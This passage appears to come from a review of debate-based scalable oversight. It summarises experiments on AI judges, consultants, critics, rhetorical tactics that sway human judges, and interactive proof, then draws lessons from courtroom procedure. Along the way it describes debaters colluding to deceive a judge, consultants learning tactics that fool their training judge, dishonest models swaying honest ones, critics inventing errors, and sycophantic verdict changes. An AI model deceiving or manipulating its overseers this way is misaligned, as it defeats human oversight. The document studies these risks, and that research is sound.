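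| Arrangement | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, but neither has read the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, each replying to the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of accuracy between single consultancy and debate come from letting the judge compare both sides. At most two could come from debaters answering each other, and those may instead come from differences in how the debaters and consultants were trained. Judges were just as accurate in debates with only one speech per side, where neither debater could reply to the other.

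Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters did not refute each other properly or the judge did not benefit when they did. The debaters were small models by the standards of 2024, so stronger ones might produce more useful rebuttals.

Training changed how the models used evidence. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. A consultant can win with whatever happens to convince its judge, but a debater who offers no evidence looks worse when its opponent offers some.

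A test with a different judge supports this. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they learned worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

None of these papers reports that a laboratory trains deployed models by debate. Kenton and colleagues name training as the next step, and Arnesen and colleagues trained a model only for research. The closest practice is the training on mathematical proofs that Li and colleagues mention. That is a visible task, but developers can often check mathematical results in other ways.

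### Stronger judges and stronger debaters

Scalable oversight has to keep working as the supervised models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how performance in four oversight games changes with a model's general ability. It measured performance with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other, and general ability with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models.

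In the debate game, judges did better as their general ability increased, while debaters' success at misleading judges stayed about the same. This pattern appeared on TruthfulQA, the logic puzzles and the hidden-story questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

Engels and colleagues find this promising, because an overseer who specialised in judging might remain effective against very persuasive debaters. The flat line for debaters is less surprising given that, when both improve, the honest one gets better at defending the truth and the dishonest one gets better at attacking it. The flat line also means that developers would have to improve the judge to get better verdicts, which fits the errors Kenton and colleagues found on the logic puzzles.

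The paper then uses these trends to estimate how well a chain of oversight would work. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so if each of two steps had a 72% chance, the chain would succeed about 52% of the time.

For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time with debate. A gap of that size means that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The other three games did much worse:

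- 13.5% for Mafia, in which villagers have to identify a secret killer
- 10.0% for finding a hidden backdoor in code
- 9.4% for a role-playing game in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer

Debate was the best of the four, but a method that fails almost half the time would not be safe enough by itself for a dangerous system. The estimated success rate falls further as the gap grows. The estimate comes from fitting lines to the results of existing models, and those trends may not hold for much stronger ones.

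Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters really oppose each other. They warn that advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge, but they don't study this problem. If that happened, the 51.7% would be too high, because the judge would no longer hear from an honest opponent.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Most of these experiments measure how often the judge is right. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that a judge who always accepted the model's own answer would score well on this measure without overseeing anything.

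Their benchmark, from April 2025, measures how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after a model argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after a model argues for that. The difference in reward is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. If the judge gave 0.9 to whichever answer the model argued for, the difference would be zero, and the model would have no incentive to argue for the true answer.

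The researchers tried the benchmark on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate gave the truth a larger advantage than any other method they tested, including letting the judge answer alone. More capable debaters increased this advantage.

This result is more favorable to debate on visible problems than Kenton and colleagues' results. But some of the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not, so they could supply reliable calculations as well as criticism. Adding turns made no significant difference, nor did letting one debater see the other's latest argument before replying. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the benefit came from exchanging rebuttals. With 100 questions and a single judge model, it is also too small to settle the matter.

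Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone, and worse than having the judge read a single argument without being able to respond. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking with the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. Khan and colleagues had found that extra rounds of questioning helped model judges in consultancies, so the effect of questioning may depend on the judge and the task.

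### Resolving disagreements without a contest

If weak judges cannot tell which of two expert arguments is better, another option is to have the experts settle more of the dispute themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, July 2026) proposes a method based on human mediation.

Two models start with different answers. They then go through the following steps:

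1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the particular premise or step on which they disagree.
2. Each reconsiders how likely its answer is to be right.
3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. If they now agree, they stop. Otherwise they repeat the process, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its first answer to the end.

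Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of expert-level questions: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). These are visible tasks, in which the judge sees the question but knows less than the models. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, a gain of 12.9 percentage points. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 points.

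In the paper's formal setup, exactly one of the two starting answers is right. By that standard, picking one at random would do about as well as the judges did with debate. This agrees with the earlier evidence that weak judges gain little from arguments about problems they can already see but cannot solve.

The paper also explains when agreement should help. Suppose a weak judge picks the right side in 55% of disputes. If the models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20% and still disagree in 30%, the final accuracy is about 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.55, or 66.5%. If they agree on the right answer in 40% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 40% and still disagree in 20%, accuracy falls to 51%, below the 55% the judge would reach by deciding every dispute. The method therefore depends on the models being reasonably good at recognising when they are wrong.

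In this calculation, the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, so the models do most of the checking and the judge matters mainly when they fail to agree. Much of the gain may therefore come from letting capable models correct their own mistakes. The original debate game lets a debater resign, but the debaters in this comparison could not change their answers, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from replacing competition with cooperation.

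Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that if a model is fundamentally dishonest, disagreement resolution is as vulnerable as debate. A dishonest model could refuse to give up a false answer or persuade an honest one to adopt it, and the judge would see two experts agreeing. Debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing the lie, though current judges often fail to recognise when it has done so. Disagreement resolution has no such reward, so it is better suited to models known to be honest.

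## Experiments on how much judges check for themselves

A judge who hears an objection can test it or take the critic's word for it. In the 2024 experiments on visible tasks, judges often failed to act on correct objections. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied the problem more directly by recording whether the judge checked anything itself before reaching a verdict.

### Adding a critic

The experiments used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. A program can check the answers to both kinds of task. The experiments compared open consultancy with proposer-critic debate, in which the same strong model played both the proposer and the critic and gave two speeches in each role. In both arrangements, a weaker model judged whether the proposed solution was correct.

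Elasky and colleagues measured macro-F1 because a judge who accepts every solution would get a misleadingly high accuracy score. The F1 score for right solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted solutions that are right and the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, so it is low if either share is low. The F1 score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

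The two judges compared earlier had about the same accuracy on 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones, but their macro-F1 scores differ. The judge who accepted every answer has a macro-F1 of only 0.46, because that judge's F1 score for wrong answers is zero. The judge who caught half of the mistakes has a macro-F1 of 0.70.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points (95% interval) | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all tasks |
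|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% in consultancy, 8.7% in debate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3%, 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7%, 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5%, 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3%, 14.9% |

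Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. A simpler judge prompt halved the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more robust estimate.

Where debate helped, it cut false endorsements by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections changed by less than three points. These figures are shares of all tasks, including those with correct solutions, so they understate how much less often the judge accepted a wrong solution. In the first pairing, only about 26% of the solutions were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 60% of those in consultancy and a third in debate.

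On the puzzles, the Opus judge wrongly rejected 21.0% and wrongly accepted 16.0% when it saw only the solution. After hearing the proposer's defence, it wrongly rejected only 2.5% but wrongly accepted 27.7%. The defence made the judge more willing to accept both right and wrong solutions. The critic reversed most of the increase in wrong acceptances.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge also has to treat the critic's view as a claim to test rather than testimony to summarise. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two.

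The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better than its judge. It was not enough for a debater to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, which was true in every pairing. The debaters solved 60–74% of the tasks but classified 76–91% of the solutions correctly.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A developer who knew that the critic was honest could therefore have used its opinion directly and done about as well. A judge is useful when the critic might gain by misleading it, but these critics had not been trained to mislead.

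To measure how much the judges checked for themselves, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and answer a fixed list of questions about each verdict. A verdict counted as verified if the judge had worked out a puzzle's rule, traced the code, built a counterexample or solved the problem itself. Opus reviewed all the puzzle transcripts and about 20 code transcripts for each type of outcome (right or wrong solution, accepted or rejected). The table gives the share of correct verdicts that the judge had verified.

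| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge's verification rate fell by 51 points once a critic had spoken, whether or not the judge also saw the later speeches. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the rate fell by 36 points after the critic's opening alone and by 14 points in full debate. Each code rate is uncertain by about 10 to 13 points, so the 14-point fall could be due to chance, but the other falls are too large for that.

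Nobody checked Opus's coding by hand, and one of the judges it rated came from its own model family. Elasky and colleagues therefore rely on differences between arrangements, which a constant bias in Opus's coding would not affect.

The gpt-oss judge checked much less in debate than in consultancy, but its macro-F1 hardly changed (0.79 in debate and 0.78 in consultancy). It may have replaced its own checking with the critic's, which was about equally good. If so, the critic added nothing to what the judge would have done by itself.

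Two transcripts illustrate the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes, but it accepted some impossibly small sums. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. After a critic explained the smallest possible sum, the judge built a new three-node example and found the error.

In the other transcript, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program had a special case for 0, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

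The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in every one, so it cannot show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis within this set of experiments, not an established law. Both puzzle pairings benefited, and the puzzles were much harder for the judges than the code, so other differences in ability could also explain the pattern. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test the critic and the judge on a sample with known answers before relying on debate.

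### Checking badly

More checking by the judge does not always help. The original judge prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the code independently. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and left its score in debate about the same.

On one problem, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that the program worked, but the judge overruled them. It claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevented this. The demand for a failing case seems to have led the judge to invent one. But the gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because it more often produced verdicts that the software could not read.

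Critics also made up errors in correct solutions, in 0.8–1.7% of puzzles and 3.0–10.7% of programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible than a false rule for a puzzle, which the judge can check against several examples.

A stronger judge needs a critic less. When Qwen3.5-122B was the judge as well as the debaters, macro-F1 in consultancy rose to 0.81 and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. A critic therefore seems most useful to a judge that cannot find the flaw but can recognise it once the critic points it out.

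### One critique instead of a debate

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict on 94–99% of tasks whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. The shorter version used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process). In the first pairing, it used 31,000 tokens per programming problem instead of 60,000.

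This agrees with the earlier finding that extra rounds rarely help AI judges. But it applies only to using debate to label answers. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts, and they leave open whether rebuttals would help in training.

More computation alone does not explain the gain. Using two consultants, each defending its own solution, was not significantly better than using one in the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, and it made the Qwen3-4B judge significantly worse. The second consultant's defence gives the judge more to read but does not independently check the first consultant's defence.

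### Rhetoric and human judges

Inattentive people had missed clear arguments in earlier debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater's style could also mislead such people. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story that the judge had not read. Each gave an account of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal.

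The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four tactics: emphasising an early piece of information (anchoring), arguing with logical fallacies, using jargon, or writing more. They applied each tactic to the true side as often as to the false one. They made 68 debates from four stories, and 369 people judged one debate each, with a bonus for naming the culprit.

The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show which tactics worked.

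Two features of the design probably increased the effect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent answered the original argument and never pointed out the new fallacy or jargon, which a real opponent could have done. But training would also select tactics that worked on the judge, and could produce subtler ones.

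Only 30% of participants correctly said which side had used a tactic. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. If noticing a tactic makes people discount it, an opponent who pointed it out might help, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, so this difference may have arisen because the two stories in which the true side spoke first were easier, rather than because of speaking order.

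Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, but the comparison does not show that doing so would make judges more accurate.

### Judges with prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied judges who already had opinions about the topic, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds.

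In 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In the same number of consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both the mainstream group and the sceptics became more accurate through debate, but only the mainstream group did significantly better than in consultancy (71.1% compared with about 56%). The sceptics reached 69.0% in debate and 64.3% in consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

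Judges often ended up agreeing with the consultant even when it was wrong. The published breakdown implies that they did so in 63% of those sessions, compared with 84% of the sessions in which it was right. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 in debates and 0.335 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better by always saying 50%.

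Consultancy was a weak baseline here too. Judges also completed an average of 8.8 debates but only 6.6 consultancies, which implies that fewer people took part in the debates. The researchers tested climate claims only with AI judges, so the evidence about human judges comes only from the COVID-19 claims. On those claims, AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time in debates, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions.

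### AI judges and the stronger debater

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much an AI judge's verdict depends on which model argues each side. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. Each of 20 judge set-ups read the facts and one argument per side, with different models randomly assigned to the two sides.

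If a judge ignored the arguments, each debater would win half the time on average. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability by how far the win rates differ from 50%. Averaged over all pairs of debaters, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pair, the stronger debater won between 63% and 91% of the time.

Judges can be right to follow the stronger debater, since a better argument may deserve to win. In eight comparisons, a model that had received the legal arguments from the real case beat a copy that had not. The margins were small, but the results suggest that judges responded partly to content. Because the cases divided experts, there is no agreed right answer to use in testing whether persuasion made the verdicts better or worse.

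A low score can also be misleading. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning appeared to be the least persuadable judge, but reversing the order of the parties changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with about 50% if it had tossed a coin each time. When it saw only an argument against its first answer, it switched 82% of the time. A developer who chose the judge least affected by the debaters' skill could therefore pick one that was barely weighing their arguments.

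Gemini 3.1 Pro was much steadier, changing its verdict in 11% of trials when the order was reversed and its answer in 7–11% when given a one-sided argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer in response to a one-sided argument alone, but it switched in more than half of the trials when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which matters less when two parties want opposite verdicts.

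Using copies of the same model as debaters would remove most of the difference in skill, but the order of the arguments could still affect the verdict. Developers can detect this effect by having the judge evaluate each debate in both orders, though that doubles the judge's work.

### Accepting only on passed checks

A proposal from September 2026, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, gives persuasion less room by making acceptance depend entirely on checks that a person carries out. There is only one AI system and no opponent. In the paper's example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts:

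1. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists everything the claim requires, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once.
2. The organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the AI system for the relevant records.
3. The organiser compares the answer with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the claim.
4. Each passed check adds evidence. The evidence score starts at 1, and the organiser divides it by the highest probability with which a false claim could pass that check.
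5. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. If the organiser runs out of rounds first, the claim fails.

If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, five passes bring the score to 32, which exceeds the 20 (1/0.05) needed for a 5% risk. This guarantee holds whatever the AI system says. A longer or more technical answer adds no evidence by itself, though it could still help a false claim if it led the person to do the check wrongly.

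The calculation allows for such mistakes. If a false claim would pass a correctly executed check with probability at most q, and the person executes the check correctly with probability at least c, then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). This bound rises as c falls, so a pass is weaker evidence for the claim when the person checks less reliably.

Random checks can also take a lot of work. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks only one, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. Reducing the risk of missing it to 5% then takes 299 passed checks, about three times as many as checking every requirement once. Random checks save work only if each has a good chance of exposing a false claim, as some tests of matrix multiplication do.

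Long reviews also risk rejecting true claims. Under the 100-item schedule, a claim must pass 302 checks to be accepted. If the person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 5% chance of passing them all. With five checks that each catch at least half of false claims, the guaranteed chance is about 95%. Both figures assume that the AI system always supplies the right records.

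The proposal returns most of the checking to the judge, who has to list the requirements, sample them and carry out every check, rather than rule on a single step that an opponent has picked out. The AI system only supplies records and explanations. The advantage is that the method does not depend on an opponent being honest, capable or unwilling to collude.

The paper takes as given the probability that each check would pass a false claim, but someone also has to justify that probability. For a schedule, it follows from the list of requirements, but there may be no complete list to sample from for a question such as whether a study's conclusions are sound.

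A critic could still suggest where to look, because the rules let the person follow up suspicious points as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. If half of the checks are random and each random check catches a false claim half of the time, the person needs 11 passes instead of five. With the extra passes, the person can let the dialogue guide the other checks without having to trust it.

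So far, the method has been tested only with AI models, in simulations on expert-level questions. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the checking model rejected most of the deliberately wrong answers. How well people would do is uncertain. The paper cites an experiment by Saunders and others (2020) in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges' assessments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

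## Evidence from courts, and what carries over to AI

Courts have used adversarial and inquisitorial procedures for centuries, but their verdicts don't show which procedure finds the truth more often. As Damaska explains in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), researchers seldom have an independent account of what happened to compare with the verdict. Some have therefore simulated trials in which they control the facts, while others have compared real lawyers who work under different incentives.

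### Who searches harder

Supporters of the adversarial model often claim that lawyers who want to win will find more of the relevant facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this claim with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in an invented criminal case. In a tavern, a man knocked his friend down and threw something at him, and the friend, still on the floor, stabbed him with a piece of glass. The court had to decide whether the stabbing was lawful self-defence.

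The students first had five chances to buy facts about the case. Each fact cost more than the last, and the students believed that the points they saved would raise their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half of the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The others were neutral. They were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also told each student whether their opponent was partisan or neutral, and controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts they bought favoured their side. For neutral students, "their side" means one of the two parties. The table shows how many facts students bought when their opponent had the same role.

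| Share of facts favouring their side | Partisan against partisan | Neutral against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

When both kinds of opponent are counted together, partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the facts favored the other side. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral students stopped once they felt sure what had happened, while partisans stopped once they had enough to win. A partisan with a weak case needed many more facts to reach that point.

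Competition hardly changed the total amount of searching. When the facts split 25–75 between the two sides, two opposing partisans together bought 44.5 facts, while two neutral students bought 42.5. Competition mainly changed how the work was divided, with the partisan on the weaker side doing more of it.

This result differs from the prediction in *Information Gatekeepers* that an adversary whose evidence costs more will collect less of it. Students on the weak side had to buy about four facts to get one that helped, three times as many as students on the strong side, but they still bought more facts overall. An honest debater whose evidence was hard to find might likewise keep looking. But in most debates the wrong answer probably has the weaker evidence, so much of the extra effort would go into defending it.

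### What reached the judge

Neutral students passed on roughly the mix of facts they had found, while partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. Lind and colleagues then combined the facts from pairs of students to see what a judge would have received from both. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of facts for and against one party.

| Facts found | Two neutral students | Two partisans | A partisan for this party, a neutral student opposite |
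|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | About 50–50 | About 50–50 | 60–40 |
| 25–75 | About 25–75 | 36–64 | 33–67 |
| 75–25 | About 75–25 | 64–36 | 88–12 |

The difference in effort explains nearly all of the shift from 25% to 36%. The partisan on the weak side bought 27.5 facts, of which about 6.9 helped, and the partisan on the strong side bought 17.0, of which about 12.8 helped. If each had reported only the helpful facts, the weak side would have supplied 35% of the facts reported, compared with 25% if they had also bought equal numbers.

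Lind and colleagues see this as protection against sampling error, since the facts investigators find may not represent all the evidence. They acknowledge that when the facts are representative, the stronger side's case looks weaker than it is. The protection is also crude, because it always shifts the evidence presented towards an even split. If investigators find a 25–75 mix, shifting it to 36–64 brings it closer to the truth when the evidence as a whole is balanced, but further away when it is 10–90.

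A judge in an AI debate could also mistake a one-sided question for a close one. Courts cannot easily tell how hard each lawyer searched for evidence, but a developer can log every search a debater runs. The judge could then learn that one debater ran ten searches to find its five quotations and the other ran a hundred.

When a partisan faced a neutral student, the partisan's side gained about ten percentage points whatever the facts were. The neutral student reported evidence for both sides, and the partisan added more for their own. A developer who pairs a neutral reviewer with a debater trained to win should expect a similar bias toward the debater's side, even if the reviewer does its job perfectly.

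These results do not show which procedure leads to better verdicts, because no judge ruled on the case. Each condition had only eight to ten students, and some had no real opponent, so the researchers had to form the pairs afterwards. The experiment also fixed the share of helpful facts, so students could not find better evidence by searching more cleverly, although such searching is much of what real investigators do.

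### Judges who expect guilt

In an earlier experiment, which Damaska describes in detail, the same researchers studied the judge instead of the lawyers. College students acted as judges and decided a similar self-defence case after hearing 50 factual statements, half of them favourable to the defendant. In the adversarial version, two people each read out one side's statements, while in the non-adversarial version one person read out all 50. The researchers had led half of the judges to expect that the defendant was guilty, and these judges convicted significantly more often when they heard one speaker rather than two. For the other judges, the number of speakers made no significant difference.

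Damaska accepts these results but doubts that they reveal much about finding the truth:

- The judges received statements of fact and apparently had to assume that they were true. Nobody found or tested any evidence, so the exercise was more like hearing closing arguments.
- The case had no correct verdict. The judges who followed their expectation of guilt may have been right.
- A procedure that reduces false convictions does not necessarily reduce the total number of mistakes, because it may acquit more guilty people.

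The judges also sat passively in both versions, although an inquisitorial judge's main task is to ask questions. The experiment therefore tested how to present finished evidence to someone with a prior belief. It suggests that having two speakers can help even when the information is identical. In a related result with AI models, Arnesen and colleagues found that most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from letting the judge compare both sides, not from the rebuttals.

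### Facts that only one side knows

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block and colleagues, 2000) reports several years of economic experiments that measured how often each procedure brought out hidden facts and how often it led to the right decision. The inquisitorial procedure did better when information was "private", and the adversarial procedure did better when it was "correlated".

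Roughly, information is private when only one party has it, and correlated when what one party knows is related to what the other knows. A likely reason for the result is that a party has to suspect a damaging fact exists before it can know what to ask about.

Two debaters who have read the same story know largely the same things, so these results favour debate in the hidden-text setting. They are less encouraging if one debater has documents or tools that the other lacks. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure was still better in that situation, but his arbitrator knew which party was better informed and treated that party's silence as evidence against it. People and AI judges may not draw that inference as reliably. Giving both debaters the same access to the evidence avoids the problem.

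### When preparation does not pay

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares real advocates who have different incentives. Philadelphia assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer, and courts appointed private lawyers for the rest. The assignment was effectively random, so the two groups should have been equally guilty on average.

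Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62% and their expected time in prison by 24%. The total number of guilty verdicts across all charges did not differ between the two groups, so public defenders mainly reduced the seriousness of the crimes their clients were convicted of and the length of their sentences.

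Anderson and Heaton interviewed judges and lawyers to find out why. Appointed lawyers earned little and received a flat fee for preparation, so extra hours earned them no extra money. They usually worked alone and depended on judges for further appointments. Public defenders had salaries and worked in teams with investigators. The interviews suggest that, for these reasons, appointed lawyers prepared their cases less thoroughly.

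The study does not show which lawyers brought courts closer to the truth. When two groups of defendants are equally guilty, different conviction rates cannot both be right, but the higher one might be closer to the true rate of guilt. The two kinds of lawyer also differed in other ways besides pay, so the study cannot isolate the effect of pay.

The results show that giving each side an advocate is not enough to ensure a thorough investigation. Both kinds of lawyer had the same duty to their clients. In AI debate, a debater that loses reward for each search would be in a similar position to a lawyer on a flat fee, who bears the cost of further investigation. The debater would still gain if a search changed the verdict in its favor, so it would probably cut back most when it was already fairly sure whether it would win or lose. A fixed computation budget, with no reward for leaving any unused,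 avoids this.

### Complaints about adversarial trials

Michael and colleagues collect several criticisms of adversarial trials from legal writers:

- **Skill:** Marvin Frankel, an American judge, objected that outcomes depend on the lawyers' skill and their stock of tricks.
- **Resources:** Findley argues that American prosecutors have more money than the defence, help from the police and forensic laboratories, and better access to the crime scene.
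- **Surprise:** Findley also notes that lawyers can keep much of their evidence secret and catch an unprepared opponent at trial.
- **Cost:** Frankel pointed out that trials are so long and expensive that plea bargains often replace them, sometimes against the client's interests.
- **Distortion:** Jerome Frank, another judge, complained that lawyers distort the facts, for example by the way they handle witnesses.

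Damaska explains how this last problem can arise without anyone acting unethically. A lawyer who prepares a witness shows, perhaps unintentionally, which answers would help. The witness may fill gaps in memory to match, and by the trial may sincerely remember events that way. Cross-examination, which Damaska quotes Frankel as calling "equally lethal for heroes and villains", can then make reliable testimony look doubtful.

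Damaska also points out that some facts suit neither party, so neither presents them. The judge or jury may want to ask about such a fact when it becomes relevant, but a passive judge has little opportunity to ask and a jury usually has none. AI debaters could omit the same kind of fact. If the judge has to pick a winner in a debate about whether a drug works, neither side gains by mentioning that the trial was too small to settle the question.

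Partisan interpretation can distort a decision even when all the evidence is available. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models two parties who offer a court rival explanations of the same evidence. If the court could always tell which explanation fits better, both parties would offer the one that fits best. But if the court makes mistakes, each party has a reason to stretch the evidence, and the decision leans towards the more extreme side. This bias shrinks as the court becomes more discerning or receives more evidence, so it should be worst when the judge is weak and the debate is short.

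### The case for judge-led investigation

Langbein (1985), in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*, argues that German civil courts avoid many of these problems by making the judge responsible for fact-finding. The lawyers still advocate for their clients by setting out claims, proposing witnesses and commenting on the evidence. But the judge decides which evidence to hear, does most of the questioning and chooses the experts, so the parties have little opportunity to coach witnesses or hire experts who will support them.

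The judge also decides the order of the investigation. If one issue could settle a case, the judge can hear the evidence on it first and stop if it does. American lawyers have to prepare every issue before the trial because they will have only one chance to present it. Much of the saving in Langbein's account therefore comes from letting one person decide when to stop.

Some critics want adversarial courts to take more control over evidence. Finkelstein's proposals for civil cases, as summarised by the Law Association of New Zealand, would give judges primary control over the questioning of witnesses and let them call witnesses themselves when justice requires it. Courts would also appoint the experts, and in suitable cases an independent examiner would question witnesses before the trial.

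Judge-led investigation has its own weakness. Damaska points out that a judge cannot ask useful questions without knowing something about the case, so continental judges read a file of what the witnesses are likely to say. The judges inevitably form a tentative theory from the file, which influences what they ask and may make them more receptive to answers that fit it. Most judges know about this danger, which reduces but does not remove it. In an adversarial trial, the lawyers ask the questions, so the judge can wait longer before forming a theory.

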